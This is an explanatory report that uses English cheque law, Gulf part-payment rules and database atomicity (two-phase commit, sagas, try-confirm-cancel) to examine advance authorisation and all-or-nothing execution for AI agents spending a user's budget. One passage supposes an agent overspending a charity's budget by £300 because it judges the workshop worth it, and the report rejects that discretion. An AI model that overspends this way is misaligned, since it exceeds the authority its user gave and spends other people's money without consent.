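# All-or-nothing execution and advance authorisation for AI agents: what the cheque rule can and cannot teach

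## The cheque rule and the proposal for AI agents

A cheque is a customer's signed order to their bank to pay someone else a stated sum on demand. In English banking practice, the bank either pays the whole sum or refuses the cheque, and it takes the money only from the account on which the customer wrote the cheque, unless the customer has told it otherwise.

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. People who use agents to buy things, edit files or send messages have the same problem as bank customers, who need to give an instruction once and still know what will have happened by the end. One solution, copied from banks, would be to authorise the whole task against a fixed budget before any step runs, and then have either every step take effect or none. This comparison is the report's own, as the legal authorities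 on cheques do not discuss AI.

### One cheque from writing to payment or return

A cheque involves three parties. The drawer is the customer who writes it, and the paying bank is the bank that holds the drawer's account. The holder is the person who possesses the cheque and is entitled to the money, usually the payee named on it. The *Bills of Exchange Act 1882* still governs cheques and classes a cheque as a bill of exchange drawn on a banker and payable on demand.

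Suppose a householder owes a roofer £1,200. She makes out a cheque to him for that amount, signs it and hands it to him. She can tear it up at any time before she hands it over, because under section 21 her commitment is incomplete and revocable until delivery. Once the roofer has the cheque he is its holder, but no money has moved. Under section 53 the cheque does not transfer any of her bank balance to him, and the bank is not liable to him on it. He has only her undertaking, under section 55, that the bank will pay when he presents the cheque and that she will compensate him if it does not.

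The roofer's request for payment is called presentment. He must make it within a reasonable time, and normally does so through his own bank, now often electronically. If the householder's bank pays, it debits her account, and her obligation to the roofer on the cheque ends. If it refuses, it dishonours the cheque and returns it, traditionally marked "Refer to drawer". The roofer can then immediately claim the £1,200 from the householder, plus interest from the day of presentment.

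Recourse of that kind can be slow. In March 2024, a claimant applied for judgment for £310,000 that the first defendant had promised by a cheque dated December 2017. Master Dagnall, a junior judge in the High Court, dealt with the application.

### The authority for each rule

The rule against part payment follows from several sections of the 1882 Act read together, though none states it expressly. A bill of exchange must be an order for "a sum certain in money". The drawer undertakes that the bank will pay it "according to its tenor", meaning as written. A cheque is dishonoured when the bank refuses payment or the holder cannot obtain it, and the Act has no separate category for a cheque that the bank has partly paid.

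In *Barclays Bank v WJ Simms and Cooke (Southern) Ltd* (1979), Mr Justice Robert Goff described a bank's basic obligation to honour its customer's cheques if the account holds enough to meet them or the bank has agreed a large enough overdraft. Otherwise, the bank has no obligation to pay. So if the householder's account holds £1,100, her bank has no duty to pay out that amount. It also has no order to do so, because the order she signed was for £1,200. That last step is an inference from the statute and the judgment, as the court did not have to decide that point.

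English law allows partial promises to pay bills of exchange, the wider class that includes cheques. The party on whom a bill is drawn may accept it for only part of the amount, but the holder may refuse the partial acceptance and treat the bill as dishonoured. Scots law went further and gave the holder of a cheque the available funds when the account could not cover the full amount, until the *Banking Act 2009* abolished the rule for cheques.

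The rule about the account has weaker support. *The Banker-Customer Contract* (Megrah, 1966) discusses *Burnett v Westminster Bank*, in which a man with accounts at two branches took a cheque form from the branch that used the bank's computer system. He altered the printed heading to name the other branch and made the cheque out for £2,800 to cover a gambling debt. The next day he telephoned the other branch and stopped the cheque. It still went to the first branch because of the magnetic characters along the bottom. Nobody there noticed the alteration, and the branch paid the cheque.

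The bank relied on a note on the cheque-book cover that restricted the forms to the account for which the bank had prepared them. The customer had seen the note but had not read it. The judge held that this was not adequate notice, so the bank lost. He added that he would have accepted the customer's signature on a cheque form that itself carried the restriction. He also doubted the customer's other arguments, including the claim that the altered cheque gave the bank no authority to debit the first account. Megrah disagreed on that point, arguing that the cheque was on its face an order to the second branch and that the bank could not charge it to the account at the first without the drawer's positive approval.

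The result in *Burnett* is therefore consistent with the account rule, but the clear statement of the rule comes from a commentator, and the judge leaned against it. The *Simms* judgment gives firmer support to the broader principle that a bank may debit a customer's account only when it acts within the customer's mandate, meaning the authority the customer has given it.

### Overdrafts and stopped cheques

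A bank may pay a cheque even when the account does not hold enough to cover it. As Robert Goff explained in *Simms*, a customer who writes such a cheque is asking the bank for an overdraft. The bank may agree or refuse. If it pays, it may debit the account as if the parties had arranged the overdraft beforehand.

The *Consumer Credit Act 1974* includes a worked example in which a customer with no overdraft arrangement writes a cheque for £20 more than his balance. He implicitly requests a £20 overdraft by writing the cheque, and the bank implicitly accepts by paying it. In the next example, a customer with £500 in credit writes a cheque for £1,300. The bank has let him overdraw by up to about £1,000 for years, so a court might well find that he has a right to the overdraft.

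The drawer can also countermand payment. Under section 75 of the 1882 Act, the bank's duty and authority to pay a cheque end when she does so or when the bank receives notice of her death. In *Simms*, a customer wrote a cheque to his builder and then countermanded it, but the bank paid it by mistake. The court allowed the bank to recover the money from the builder.

Robert Goff contrasted this with a bank that pays because it wrongly believes the account has enough money. That bank has in effect granted an overdraft, so it can claim the money from its customer but ordinarily cannot recover it from the payee. A bank that overlooks a stop instruction has no authority to pay, so it cannot debit the customer, and the customer still owes the payee. The law therefore treats spending too much and spending without permission as different errors, and different people bear the loss.

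### What the rule would mean for an agent

An agent acts on the world through tool calls. A tool call is one request to outside software, such as to make a payment, edit a file or send an email. The change a tool call makes outside the model is its effect.

Suppose a small charity asks an agent to arrange a workshop for £3,000. The agent pays £1,200 for a room, emails the invitations, and then asks a caterer for a price. The caterer quotes £2,100, which is £300 more than remains. The charity now has a room and invited guests who expect lunch, but not enough left in the budget to provide it. This state, in which some of the effects a task needs have happened and others have not, is called partial execution.

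The proposal that the cheque suggests is really four claims:

1. Someone authorises the whole task before its first step runs.
2. The authorisation fixes the amount that the task may use.
3. The agent may draw only on the source that the authorisation names.
4. Either all of the task's effects happen or none of them do.

A system can satisfy some of these without the rest, though they are easy to confuse. If the charity had given its agent a prepaid card loaded with £3,000, it would have fixed the amount and the source, but the agent would still have paid for the room and then been unable to afford the food. If the charity had approved a complete plan with firm prices, it would have seen the £3,300 total and stopped before booking anything, so it would not have needed a way to undo a booking. But this works only if the caterer's price is known before the work starts.

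Cheque law partly supports the claim about a fixed amount, but it is less rigid than "fixed" suggests. Under section 9 of the 1882 Act, a sum can be certain even if it carries interest, falls due in stated instalments or depends on an exchange rate, as long as the order itself specifies how to work out the figure. If someone later changes the sum without the drawer's consent, section 64 generally releases her from liability on the cheque.

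Section 20 of the Act also covers signed blanks. A person who signs a blank paper and hands it over to be made into a bill gives the recipient apparent authority to fill in any amount. The recipient is supposed to keep strictly to what the signer allowed. If he does not, anyone who then takes the completed document in good faith and for value can still enforce it against the signer. A user who gives an AI agent a saved payment card with no limit is exposed in much the same way as the signer, with the agent in the recipient's position.

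The named source fits less well. Under section 3, an order to pay only out of a particular fund is not a bill of exchange, although the drawer may indicate which account the bank should debit. The restriction to one account therefore binds the bank in its dealings with its customer but does not limit what the customer owes. If the account is empty, the roofer can still pursue the householder's other assets. Similarly, restricting an agent's source of funds would control where it could spend from, but the charity would still owe for whatever the agent had validly ordered in its name.

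### Where the comparison is weak

The most obvious difficulty is that a cheque is a single payment, while a task usually has several steps. Under the 1882 Act, a document that orders any act in addition to the payment of money is not a bill of exchange, and so cannot be a cheque. A bank that must pay in full or not at all only has to decide whether to make one debit, whereas an agent arranging an event may have to cancel a room it has already booked because the caterer is too expensive.

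The closer banking equivalent of the workshop is a pair of cheques, £1,200 to the venue and £2,100 to the caterer, both drawn on an account that holds £3,000. The bank can follow the rule for each cheque by paying the venue and returning the caterer's cheque, which again leaves the charity with a room and no food. If both cheques had arrived on the same day, the bank could have chosen which one to pay. So banking practice supports all-or-nothing treatment of a single payment, but it offers no precedent for a group of payments, which is the case that matters for agents.

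Timing is also a problem, because an ordinary cheque authorises payment before the bank checks the funds. The householder may have £2,000 in her account when she signs on Monday and £300 when the cheque reaches her bank on Thursday. Unless she uses a special form such as a certified cheque, nobody sets the money aside in between. The proposal for agents goes further and requires some assurance, before the first step, that there will be money for the last one.

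The user's right to stop an agent raises another problem. With a single payment, the customer's countermand arrives either before or after the bank has paid. But if the charity tells its agent to stop when the agent has paid for the room and not yet ordered the food, the stop itself causes partial execution. A user's power to interrupt an agent therefore conflicts with a guarantee of all-or-nothing execution unless the earlier effects can be reversed, and the invitations cannot be unsent.

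The overdraft does not carry over easily to AI agents either. When a bank pays a cheque on an empty account, it lends its own money and risks not getting it back. An agent that exceeds its budget by £300 because the workshop seems worth it is spending the charity's money, so the agent should not have the discretion to overspend, even if someone else does.

Finally, a payment can satisfy all four claims and still be disastrous for the customer. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered a couple whom fraudsters had deceived into sending £700,000 from the wife's account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The bank telephoned her before each of the two transfers, and she confirmed both. She had authorised each payment in advance, for a definite sum, from her own account, and the bank had carried it out completely. The court held that the bank had no duty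 to refuse the payments, because a bank has a strict duty to follow a customer's clear instruction when the account is in credit, whether or not the payment is wise.

The UK Supreme Court treated instructions from a customer's agent differently. A person with authority to sign cheques for a customer has no authority to defraud that customer, so a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud must check with the customer before it pays. The court was considering dishonest people rather than software, but an order from an AI agent looks more like an instruction from a customer's agent than a cheque signed by the customer, because the user set the task and the model chose the payee and the amount.

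## Whether part of a result is better than none

English banks do not pay part of a cheque when the account is short. Scottish banks used to freeze the money in the account until the parties settled the matter, and banks in several Gulf states now have to pay that money to the cheque's holder. Comparing these rules helps to show when an AI agent should complete part of a task and when it should leave the task alone.

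### Scotland's "funds attached" rule

Until 2009, presenting a cheque to a Scottish bank gave the holder a legal right to the money in the drawer's account, up to the amount of the cheque. If the account held too little, the right covered whatever was there. Section 254 of the *Banking Act 2009*, headed *Abolition for cheques*, defines this as the "funds attached" rule.

It sounds like part payment, but the holder did not get the cash. Hansard (2000) records a House of Lords debate in which Viscount Younger of Leckie, who chaired a bank and was proposing a bill to abolish the rule, explained what happened. The bank had to set the money aside immediately, and its customer could not use it until one of five things happened:

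1. The holder presented the cheque again, and the account could now cover it.
2. The holder gave the cheque back to the drawer, who then showed the bank that the holder had dropped the claim.
3. The drawer produced a written declaration from the holder giving up the claim.
4. Five years passed.
5. The parties reached a judicial settlement.

If the householder who owed her roofer £1,200 had banked in Scotland with £1,100 in her account, the roofer would have received nothing and she would have lost the use of all £1,100. She could have ended the freeze quickly by paying in another £100. Otherwise, ending it would have required a court's intervention, a five-year wait, or the cooperation of the roofer, to whom she had just given a bad cheque. Younger warned that a freeze like this could wreck a small company.

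He told the Lords, without naming a source, that the rule inconvenienced customers in as many as 100,000 cases a year. The Committee of Scottish Clearing Bankers had estimated that the rule cost the banks up to £225,000 a year. Those figures imply a bank cost of only about £2.25 per case, so the more serious harm was presumably to customers who could not use their own money. Nobody in the debate estimated the size of that harm or the rule's value to creditors, although the rule did stop a debtor from emptying the account after the cheque had arrived.

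Abolition met little opposition. The Law Society of Scotland supported it, and Lord McIntosh of Haringey, replying for the government, said that "attachment of funds has no friends". The bill passed its second reading that evening, but section 254 did not end the rule for cheques until nine years later, on 12 April 2009. The rule still applies in Scotland to other bills of exchange, under section 53 of the *Bills of Exchange Act 1882*.

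The Scottish rule shows the risk of a state between "all" and "nothing". Holding money for someone keeps it safe for them but stops everyone else from using it, much as an unfinished database transaction can lock records that other users need. If an agent holds a room and the money to pay for it while it looks for a caterer, the hold needs a short deadline, and ending it should not depend on the venue's goodwill.

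### The £100 cheque and the £90 balance

In the same debate, Lord Mackay of Ardbrecknish asked why banks did not pay what they could. He imagined someone presenting a cheque for £100 when the account held £90. It seemed unfair to him that this person should leave with nothing instead of taking the £90 and arguing about the other £10.

Younger replied that, without the Scottish rule, the bank would return the cheque and talk to the customer who had written it. She might decide that the holder should not present it again, or she might write a new cheque for £90, which the bank would pay, and still owe £10. He said the Scottish rule prevented this "sensible dialogue".

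His answer shows that the English rule is compatible with part payment. The rule only stops the bank from making a part payment that nobody has ordered. But his answer does not fully meet Mackay's complaint, because the payee gets his £90 only if the drawer is willing to write the second cheque and has not spent the money in the meantime.

A part payment that is plainly good for the payee can still be bad for the drawer, so there is a case for letting her decide. She may need the £90 for wages on Friday, and if the bank gives it to the first creditor who presents a cheque, she cannot pay her staff.

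### Countries where the payee gets what is there

An international treaty had adopted Mackay's position almost seventy years earlier. Under Article 34 of the uniform law in the League of Nations' *Convention Providing a Uniform Law for Cheques* (1931), drawn up in Geneva, the holder may not refuse partial payment. The bank can require a receipt and a note of the payment on the cheque. Article 34 does not itself require the bank to offer partial payment.

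The Geneva law also makes it harder for the drawer to countermand a cheque. A countermand takes effect only after the period for presenting the cheque ends, which is eight days for a cheque payable in the country where it was issued. So the part-payment rule belongs to a system that generally protects the payee more than English law does.

The United Arab Emirates moved towards mandatory part payment in stages. Under its older law, the bank paid part of a cheque only if the holder asked. A legal consultant writing in Gulf News' *Legal Perspective* reported that the holder had to consent in writing and that most businesses did not know about the option. Writing a bad cheque was then a crime, and in his view a holder who accepted part payment could only bring a civil claim for the rest. The holder would therefore have had good reason to refuse the £90, since the threat of prosecution might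 have made the writer of the cheque pay the whole £100.

The law changed on 2 January 2022. The bank must now pay what is available unless the holder refuses, according to the Central Bank of the UAE's *Q&A on the new amendments to the Commercial Transactions Law*. The central bank explains that a creditor may want to "save whatever can be saved" when the debtor is in financial trouble. Article 648 of the current commercial code, in UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law No. (50) of 2022* (2022), keeps the rule. The bank writes the payment on the back of the cheque and returns it to the holder with a certificate. Under Article 667, the holder of a cheque that the bank has marked as unpaid for lack of funds can apply for enforcement without first winning a lawsuit.

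Part payment was one piece of a larger reform. According to the official announcement, *The Central Bank, the Ministry of Economy and the Ministry of Justice* (2021), the country was also ending most prosecutions for cheques without funds and wanted faster civil remedies in their place. If fewer payees ended up in court afterwards, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from part payment.

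Qatar adopted almost the same wording in 2024. *Qatar introduces a new commercial law amendment regarding cheques* (2024), a legal commentary on Mondaq, points out that the law does not require the bank to ask whether the holder wants a part payment, so silence seems to count as consent. At CBI, a UAE bank, the holder of a returned cheque must instead take the cheque, the return certificate and identification to the drawer's bank to get a part payment (*Partial Cheque Payment*). A busy creditor who does nothing could therefore receive £90 under the Qatari procedure and nothing under CBI's, even though the two laws are nearly the same.

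Oman has gone furthest. *Oman's central bank rolls out partial payment cheque clearing system* (Times of Oman, 2025) reported that since 15 December 2025 payees have had to accept part payment on cheques of any size. They can present the cheque again for the remainder and keep their legal claim to it. Before this, banks returned the cheque unpaid, according to *Central Bank of Oman rolls out partial payment cheque system* (Oman Observer). When the system started, the central bank said it hoped to improve cash flow and reduce legal disputes, but these are not yet results.

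Bank Dhofar's *Partial Payment of Cheques*, a page of answers for the Omani bank's customers, describes how part payment works. A payee can present a cheque up to three times. On a cheque for 100 rials, he might collect 90 on the first attempt and 4 on the second. If the account is empty on the third, the bank treats the last 6 as dishonoured. He can sue before the third attempt, because each part payment also counts as a return of the unpaid balance. The bank says part payment is mandatory for banks "if requested by the payee", which is hard to reconcile with the reports that payees have no choice.

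Bahrain may be the next country to adopt part-payment rules. In May 2026 its central bank asked retail banks to comment on the draft rules in *CBB Draft Resolutions Pursuant to Law No. (23) of 2025* (2026).

The English rule against paying part of a cheque is a legal choice, and cheques work well without it. The example of the banks is therefore not a strong enough argument for making agents act on an all-or-nothing basis.

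### Several cheques at once

Younger also described what banks outside Scotland did when several cheques together exceeded the account balance. When he opened the debate, he said that a bank could pay the cheques that the balance covered and return the others. Baroness Carnegy of Lour asked how the bank would choose. In his reply, he instead said that the bank returned all of them and asked the customer which ones the payees should present again.

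His second version comes closer to treating the cheques as a single unit, since no money moves until someone has looked at the whole group. But the pause is for deciding which cheques to pay, so some creditors are still paid and others are not. Hansard does not show which version was the usual practice.

UAE law gives banks less discretion. Under Article 653, if the account cannot cover all the cheques that arrive together, the bank pays them in date order. If two cheques from the same book have the same date, the one with the lower number normally goes first. Whether the venue or the caterer was paid in full could therefore depend on which cheque the charity happened to write first. If it wrote the venue's first, the venue would get its £1,200 and the caterer could take the remaining £1,800. If it wrote the caterer's first, the caterer would get £2,100 and the venue £900. The charity would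 still owe £300 in both cases, but it might be much easier to persuade a caterer to serve a cheaper lunch than a venue to open for £900.

An order of payment fixed in advance is predictable and prevents favouritism, but it does not reflect what the payments are for. An agent that works through its task list from top to bottom until the money runs out has the same weakness.

### When a part is worth having

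Mackay's question is easy to answer for debts because money owed is divisible. A goal is divisible when each part is worth about as much on its own as it adds to the whole. Paying £90 of a £100 debt removes nine-tenths of it, and the last £10 is worth £10 whether it arrives now or next month.

In many tasks, one step is useful only if another succeeds. A traveller to a country that requires a visa needs both the visa and a way to get there, such as a flight, and either is useless to her without the other.

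Take two people who each have £500 and need £570. One owes a debt of £570. The other wants to take a trip that is worth £800 to her, with a non-refundable ticket at £450 and a visa at £120. Her agent buys the ticket first and then has only £50 left for the visa. Both people are £70 short, but they end up in very different positions:

| | Nothing done | Part done | Everything done |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
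| Debt still owed | £570 | £70 | £0 |
| Traveller's net gain or loss | £0 | −£450 | £230 |

The debtor has done most of what he needed to do, but the traveller has spent 79% of the trip's cost and would have been better off if her agent had done nothing.

Before an agent starts a task, someone should compare the value of stopping at each point where it might stop with the value of not starting. If every stopping point is at least as good as not starting, the task doesn't need an all-or-nothing guarantee. If some are worse, the guarantee has value, and how much depends on how likely those stopping points are and how bad they would be.

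The possibility of finishing later complicates the test. The traveller might find the missing £70 before her flight. If she would lose the fare by waiting and buys the ticket now, she gains £230 if she finds the money and loses £450 if she does not. If the probability of finding it is p, she should buy only if 230p is greater than 450(1 − p), so p must be above about 66%.

Once she has the ticket, the calculation is different. Perhaps the airline offers to refund £90 in taxes if she cancels today. If she keeps the ticket, she has a chance p of spending another £120 to get a trip worth £800, a gain of £680. Keeping it is better if 680p is greater than 90, so p only has to be above about 13%. If p is really 30%, her agent should never have bought the ticket, but it also should not cancel it now, as a system that automatically reversed every incomplete task would.

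Real tasks often fall somewhere in between. The charity's workshop seems interdependent, since people expected lunch, but a room without catering still has some value if the guests can bring sandwiches. Debts can also be less divisible than they look. A roofer who needs £1,200 by noon to buy a van at auction may have no immediate use for £1,100, though he can spend it later. Whether a part has value depends on what people intend to do with it, and a payment system or an agent often lacks that information.

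### Who should decide

Cheque systems differ in who decides whether part payment is better than none. In Younger's example the drawer decides, because only she can write the second cheque for £90. In the UAE and Qatar the holder can refuse part payment. Under the Geneva rule, and in Oman according to newspaper reports, he must accept it. That is defensible for a debt, since he loses little by taking the money and can still claim the rest. It would be much less defensible to make a traveller accept a ticket without a visa.

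With an AI agent, the person whose money is at stake is usually also the person who wants the result. The charity is both paying for the workshop and holding it, so the charity should decide whether a room without lunch is acceptable. The agent can find out the prices and explain the options, but it should not decide for itself that sandwiches are an acceptable substitute. Other people may also be affected. For example, a guest who has already bought a train ticket loses out if the charity cancels, and he is unlikely to be consulted.

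Younger's conversation between bank and customer happens before any money moves. An agent should ask its question at the same stage, while the charity can still choose a cheaper room, a cheaper lunch or no workshop.

When the user does not answer, the agent needs a default. It can reasonably treat silence as consent to a part payment on a debt, but for the trip it should buy nothing. The agent should not apply that cautious default to everything. If a landlord tells it to warn ten tenants about a gas leak and it has contact details for only nine, it should warn the nine immediately.

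## What atomic means in computing

The traveller who ended up with a ticket and no visa needed a system that would buy her both or neither. Databases have offered that kind of guarantee for decades, and computer scientists call it atomicity.

A program groups several steps into a transaction by marking where the group begins and ends. Committing the transaction makes all its effects final, and aborting it discards them all. The transaction is atomic if it can only end in one of those two ways, even if the computer loses power halfway through. The steps still happen one after another, so a debit may briefly exist without its matching credit, but atomicity requires that either both or neither remain at the end.

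The usual definition of atomicity comes from Haerder and Reuter's *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (1983), which lists four properties of a transaction under the acronym ACID. Atomicity is the all-or-nothing property. Consistency means that a transaction commits only results that the database's rules allow. Isolation hides a transaction's unfinished work from others running at the same time, and durability means that committed results survive later failures.

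Their definition of atomicity also requires that users always know which state they are in, which people tend to forget. A charity whose payment has either fully happened or not happened at all still has a problem if it cannot find out which, as can happen when a reply gets lost.

### What atomicity leaves out

An atomic transaction can still interfere with another transaction. Suppose the charity runs two agents on one account that holds £3,000, and both agents' transactions read the balance before either changes it. One subtracts £1,200 for the room and writes back £1,800. The other subtracts £500 for printing and writes back £2,500. If the printing transaction writes last, the account shows £2,500 when it should show £1,300. Both transactions completed in full, so each was atomic, but they were not isolated from each other.

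Atomicity often depends on isolation. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, considered a transaction that reads another's unfinished changes and then commits. If the other transaction later aborts, the system has to undo its changes, but it can no longer undo the committed work that relied on them. Databases therefore normally hide a transaction's changes from other transactions until it commits.

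Atomicity also does not make a transaction correct. A transfer of £12,000 to the roofer, who charged £1,200, can still be atomic. The consistency property catches only breaches of rules written into the database, such as an overdraft limit, and the roofer's price is not one of those rules. Once a mistaken transaction has committed, the only remedy Haerder and Reuter allow is to run another transaction that counteracts it.

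Atomicity is also separate from permission. In System R, an experimental IBM database, the upper layer of the software handled authorisation and the lower layer handled transactions, according to Gray, McJones and colleagues in *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*. A bank clerk could steal £1,200 by moving it to his own account in a correctly executed transaction, because atomicity ensures only that the transfer happens in full or not at all.

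### A transfer within one database

The householder now pays her roofer by transfer, and her bank keeps both accounts in a database that works like System R. She has £2,000 and he has £300. The program begins a transaction, takes £1,200 from her balance and adds it to his. For each change, the system writes a log entry with the old and new balances, which are £2,000 and £800 for her account and £300 and £1,500 for his. Locks keep other transactions away from both balances until the transfer ends.

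When the program issues a commit request, the system adds a commit record to the log and forces all of the transfer's log entries onto the disk, with the commit record last. The transaction commits at the instant that record reaches the disk. At that point, the new balances may still be only in memory, which a crash would erase.

The system must also save the log entries before it overwrites the old balances on the disk. Otherwise a crash could leave £800 in the householder's account and no record that she had ever had £2,000.

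After a crash, the system starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the database, and reads the log to see which transactions have a commit record. It reverses any saved changes from transactions without one, and repeats any missing changes from transactions with one. The result depends only on when the crash came:

| Moment of the crash | Commit record on disk? | Householder after recovery | Roofer after recovery |
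|---|---|---:|---:|
| Between the debit and the credit | No | £2,000 | £300 |
| After the credit, before the commit record reaches the disk | No | £2,000 | £300 |
| After the commit record reaches the disk | Yes | £800 | £1,500 |

The computer may crash again during recovery, so the system must be able to repeat recovery safely. It can safely set a balance to £800 twice, but it must not subtract £1,200 twice. Gray describes the usual precaution, a version or sequence number that shows whether the system has already made a change.

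The procedure does not check that the credit will work before it makes the debit. If the program finds the roofer's account closed, it aborts, and the system puts the £1,200 back. Such failures were routine. Gray and colleagues reported that about 97% of transactions succeeded, and that most of the others failed because a user had entered something wrong or cancelled. A system running one transaction per second had to undo about two a minute, so undoing a transaction had to be nearly as fast as running one.

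System R could also undo part of a transaction. In one example, a ticket agent books a journey flight by flight, and the program sets a save point before and after each booking. If a flight is unavailable, the ticket agent can go back to the last good save point and try a different flight without losing the earlier ones. The program commits the reservation and prints the ticket only when the whole journey is ready. An AI agent could use the same facility to replace an expensive caterer with a cheaper one while keeping its provisional room booking.

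The guarantee has limits even within one database. Gray and colleagues called the transaction model "an unrealizable ideal" because every recovery method sometimes fails. They imagined 10,000 installations whose archive copies each failed once in a hundred years. That would mean about eight data losses a month across all of them (they wrote one a month, which looks like an arithmetic slip).

### A transfer across two databases

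The problem becomes harder if the bank keeps personal accounts in one database and business accounts in another. Each database can make its own half of the transfer atomic, but neither controls the other half. If the personal database commits the debit and the business database aborts the credit, £1,200 leaves the personal account and never reaches the business account.

The standard solution is two-phase commit. One program acts as the coordinator and the databases are the participants. *Distributed Recovery*, a chapter of a textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, sets out the procedure:

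1. The coordinator asks each database to vote on whether to commit.
2. A database that is able to commit saves its changes and its vote on disk, and then votes yes. A database that is not able to commit votes no and aborts its part.
3. If every vote is yes, the coordinator writes a commit record in its own log and tells the databases to commit. If any vote is no, or does not arrive in time, it tells them to abort.
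4. Each database carries out the decision.

Gray compared this to a wedding. The minister asks both partners, and either can back out until they have said "I do". Similarly, a database can abort for any reason before it votes yes. After that, it may not abort on its own, and it must be able to commit even if it crashes and restarts first.

Gray and Lamport (2004) state the requirement more exactly in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*. No participant may commit if another aborts, and none may reverse its outcome. None may commit until all have been ready to commit. A protocol that aborted every transaction would satisfy these rules, so they add that the transaction must commit if every participant is ready and nothing fails. AI agents need the same condition, because an agent that never acted would satisfy the other rules.

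### When the coordinator fails

Suppose the personal database has voted yes and the coordinator crashes before sending it the decision. The database cannot abort the debit, because the coordinator may already have sent a commit instruction to the business database. It cannot commit the debit either, because the business database may have voted no. It has to keep the householder's balance locked until it receives the decision.

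A participant that has voted yes but not heard the decision can ask the business database. If the business database has received the decision, it can pass the decision on. If it has not voted yet, it can abort, and the participant can then safely abort too. But if it has also voted yes and heard nothing, both must wait for the decision.

Even if both databases voted yes, they cannot agree between themselves to commit, because the coordinator might have given up waiting for one of the votes and decided to abort. They cannot agree to abort either, because the coordinator's log may contain a commit record that will take effect when it restarts.

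The householder then has money she cannot use, like a customer under the old Scottish cheque rule, although neither she nor the roofer has done anything wrong.

Database manuals describe this as a practical danger. PostgreSQL's *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, a page from an older manual for a widely used database, explains that a transaction that is ready to commit can survive a crash and keep holding its locks. It advises administrators to disable the feature unless they have a separate program to make sure such transactions end promptly. Crunchy Data's *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, from a later edition of the manual, repeats the warning about locks.

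Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit protocol can reduce the danger by replacing the single coordinator with a group, which can proceed as long as a majority of its members are working. A group of three can therefore tolerate the loss of one coordinator, and a group of five the loss of two, but the protocol requires more messages. Gray and Lamport also found that the textbook's remedy did not explain what a participant should do if two programs both claimed to be the coordinator.

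Another approach is to make the participants more reliable. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) recommends two-phase commit among participants that are each a group of computers with copies of the same data. *Marlin* (2025) describes cloud databases that keep their logs in shared storage, so that a working computer can write to the log of one that has stopped responding. But *Distributed Recovery* explains that any protocol of this kind can still leave a participant waiting if communication can fail or if all the computers can fail at once.

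These remedies also assume cooperation that is normal within one company but rare between companies. A caterer is unlikely to let a charity's software write to its log, or to keep a date free indefinitely because the charity's computer has crashed.

### Actions that a system cannot undo

The effects discussed so far have all been changes to records. Gray divided a system's actions into three classes according to what the system must do about them after a failure. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no repair. The system can and must undo or repeat protected actions, such as updating a balance. It cannot undo real actions, and Gray's examples of these were operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings.

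He illustrated the difference with the story of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the labyrinth and followed it back out after killing the Minotaur. The string worked as a log that let Theseus reverse his journey, but it did not bring the Minotaur back to life.

Since a system cannot undo a real action, Gray's solution was to delay it. During the transaction, the system only records what it must do. Once the transaction has committed, the system performs the action, using a number on each entry to discard duplicates. A cash machine that followed this method would commit the debit before dispensing the notes. If the notes jammed, the debit would already be final, and the bank would need another transaction to refund the customer.

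The charity's agent could treat its invitations this way, writing the emails but sending them only once the room and the lunch were settled. This works only if no earlier step depends on the result of sending them. If the caterer cannot give a price without knowing how many people are coming, the invitations have to go out before the agent knows whether the charity can afford lunch.

Delaying a group of real actions also does not make the group atomic. An agent may wait until everything else is settled before sending forty emails, and the mail server may still fail after the twentieth. The delay kept invitations from going out too early, but half the guests still have not received one. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies a classification like Gray's to AI agents' tool calls and faces the same limit.

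### Sagas and compensation

Long tasks cause trouble even when every step is a booking that someone can cancel. Gray gave the example of a travel agent who arranges flights, a car and hotel rooms for a customer, who may then cancel the trip. The customer sees the whole trip as one transaction, but the airline sees the flight booking as a complete transaction of its own, which the travel agent cannot abort. The travel agent can only cancel the flight, which is a new transaction with the airline.

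Locking everything until the customer returns from holiday is not a realistic alternative. Transactions in 1981 typically lasted a second or two. Gray estimated that the frequency of deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other forever, rises with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size would make them sixteen times as common.

He suggested logging, for each completed step, the action that would offset it and the details needed to carry it out. If the task failed, the system would run those actions. Where no automatic remedy existed, the action might be to send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

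*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a similar idea for long transactions that tie up a database and delay shorter ones. A long transaction is a saga if a programmer can write it as a sequence of smaller transactions and other transactions can run between them. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence succeeds or compensating transactions run to "amend a partial execution".

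"Amend" is weaker than "erase". Suppose the charity's agent books the room as the first step of a saga and then can't find an affordable caterer. It cancels the room, but the venue keeps a £200 fee. The charity has paid for a workshop it won't hold, so the result is neither all nor nothing. Another group may also have asked for the room that morning and gone elsewhere. Although each booking was atomic, the saga as a whole was not, because outsiders could see and react to its unfinished state.

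Compensation also has to preserve the effects of anything that has happened since the original action. If the charity pays £1,200 for the room and then £500 for printing, its balance falls from £3,000 to £1,300. A full refund for the room should bring the balance to £2,500. Restoring the balance from before the room payment, as the database did after its crash, would bring it back to £3,000 and leave out the £500 spent on printing.

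Adding the £1,200 back works because the order of additions and subtractions does not matter. Gray wrote that nobody knew how far this trick would generalise. Anyone designing a compensation for another kind of action has to work out a suitable remedy. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues have built a system that looks up and runs such remedies for AI agents (*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, 2026).

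### Try, then confirm or cancel

A less costly method is to reserve things before buying them. In the try-confirm-cancel pattern, a program asks each supplier for a provisional reservation, then either confirms all the reservations or cancels them all. In Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol*, the resources stay reserved until the program confirms or cancels, and cancelling makes them available to others again.

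With this pattern, the charity's agent would ask the venue to hold the room at £1,200 and the caterer to hold the date at £2,100. The total is £300 over budget, so the agent would cancel both holds, and the charity would spend nothing. If another caterer offered to hold the date at £1,700, the total would be £2,900 and the agent could confirm both.

However, suppliers have to offer such holds. In *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, Pardon and Pautasso designed a version that works over ordinary web requests without changing the web's basic protocol, but it assumes that each service supports the pattern, so a venue whose website has only a "Book now" button cannot take part.

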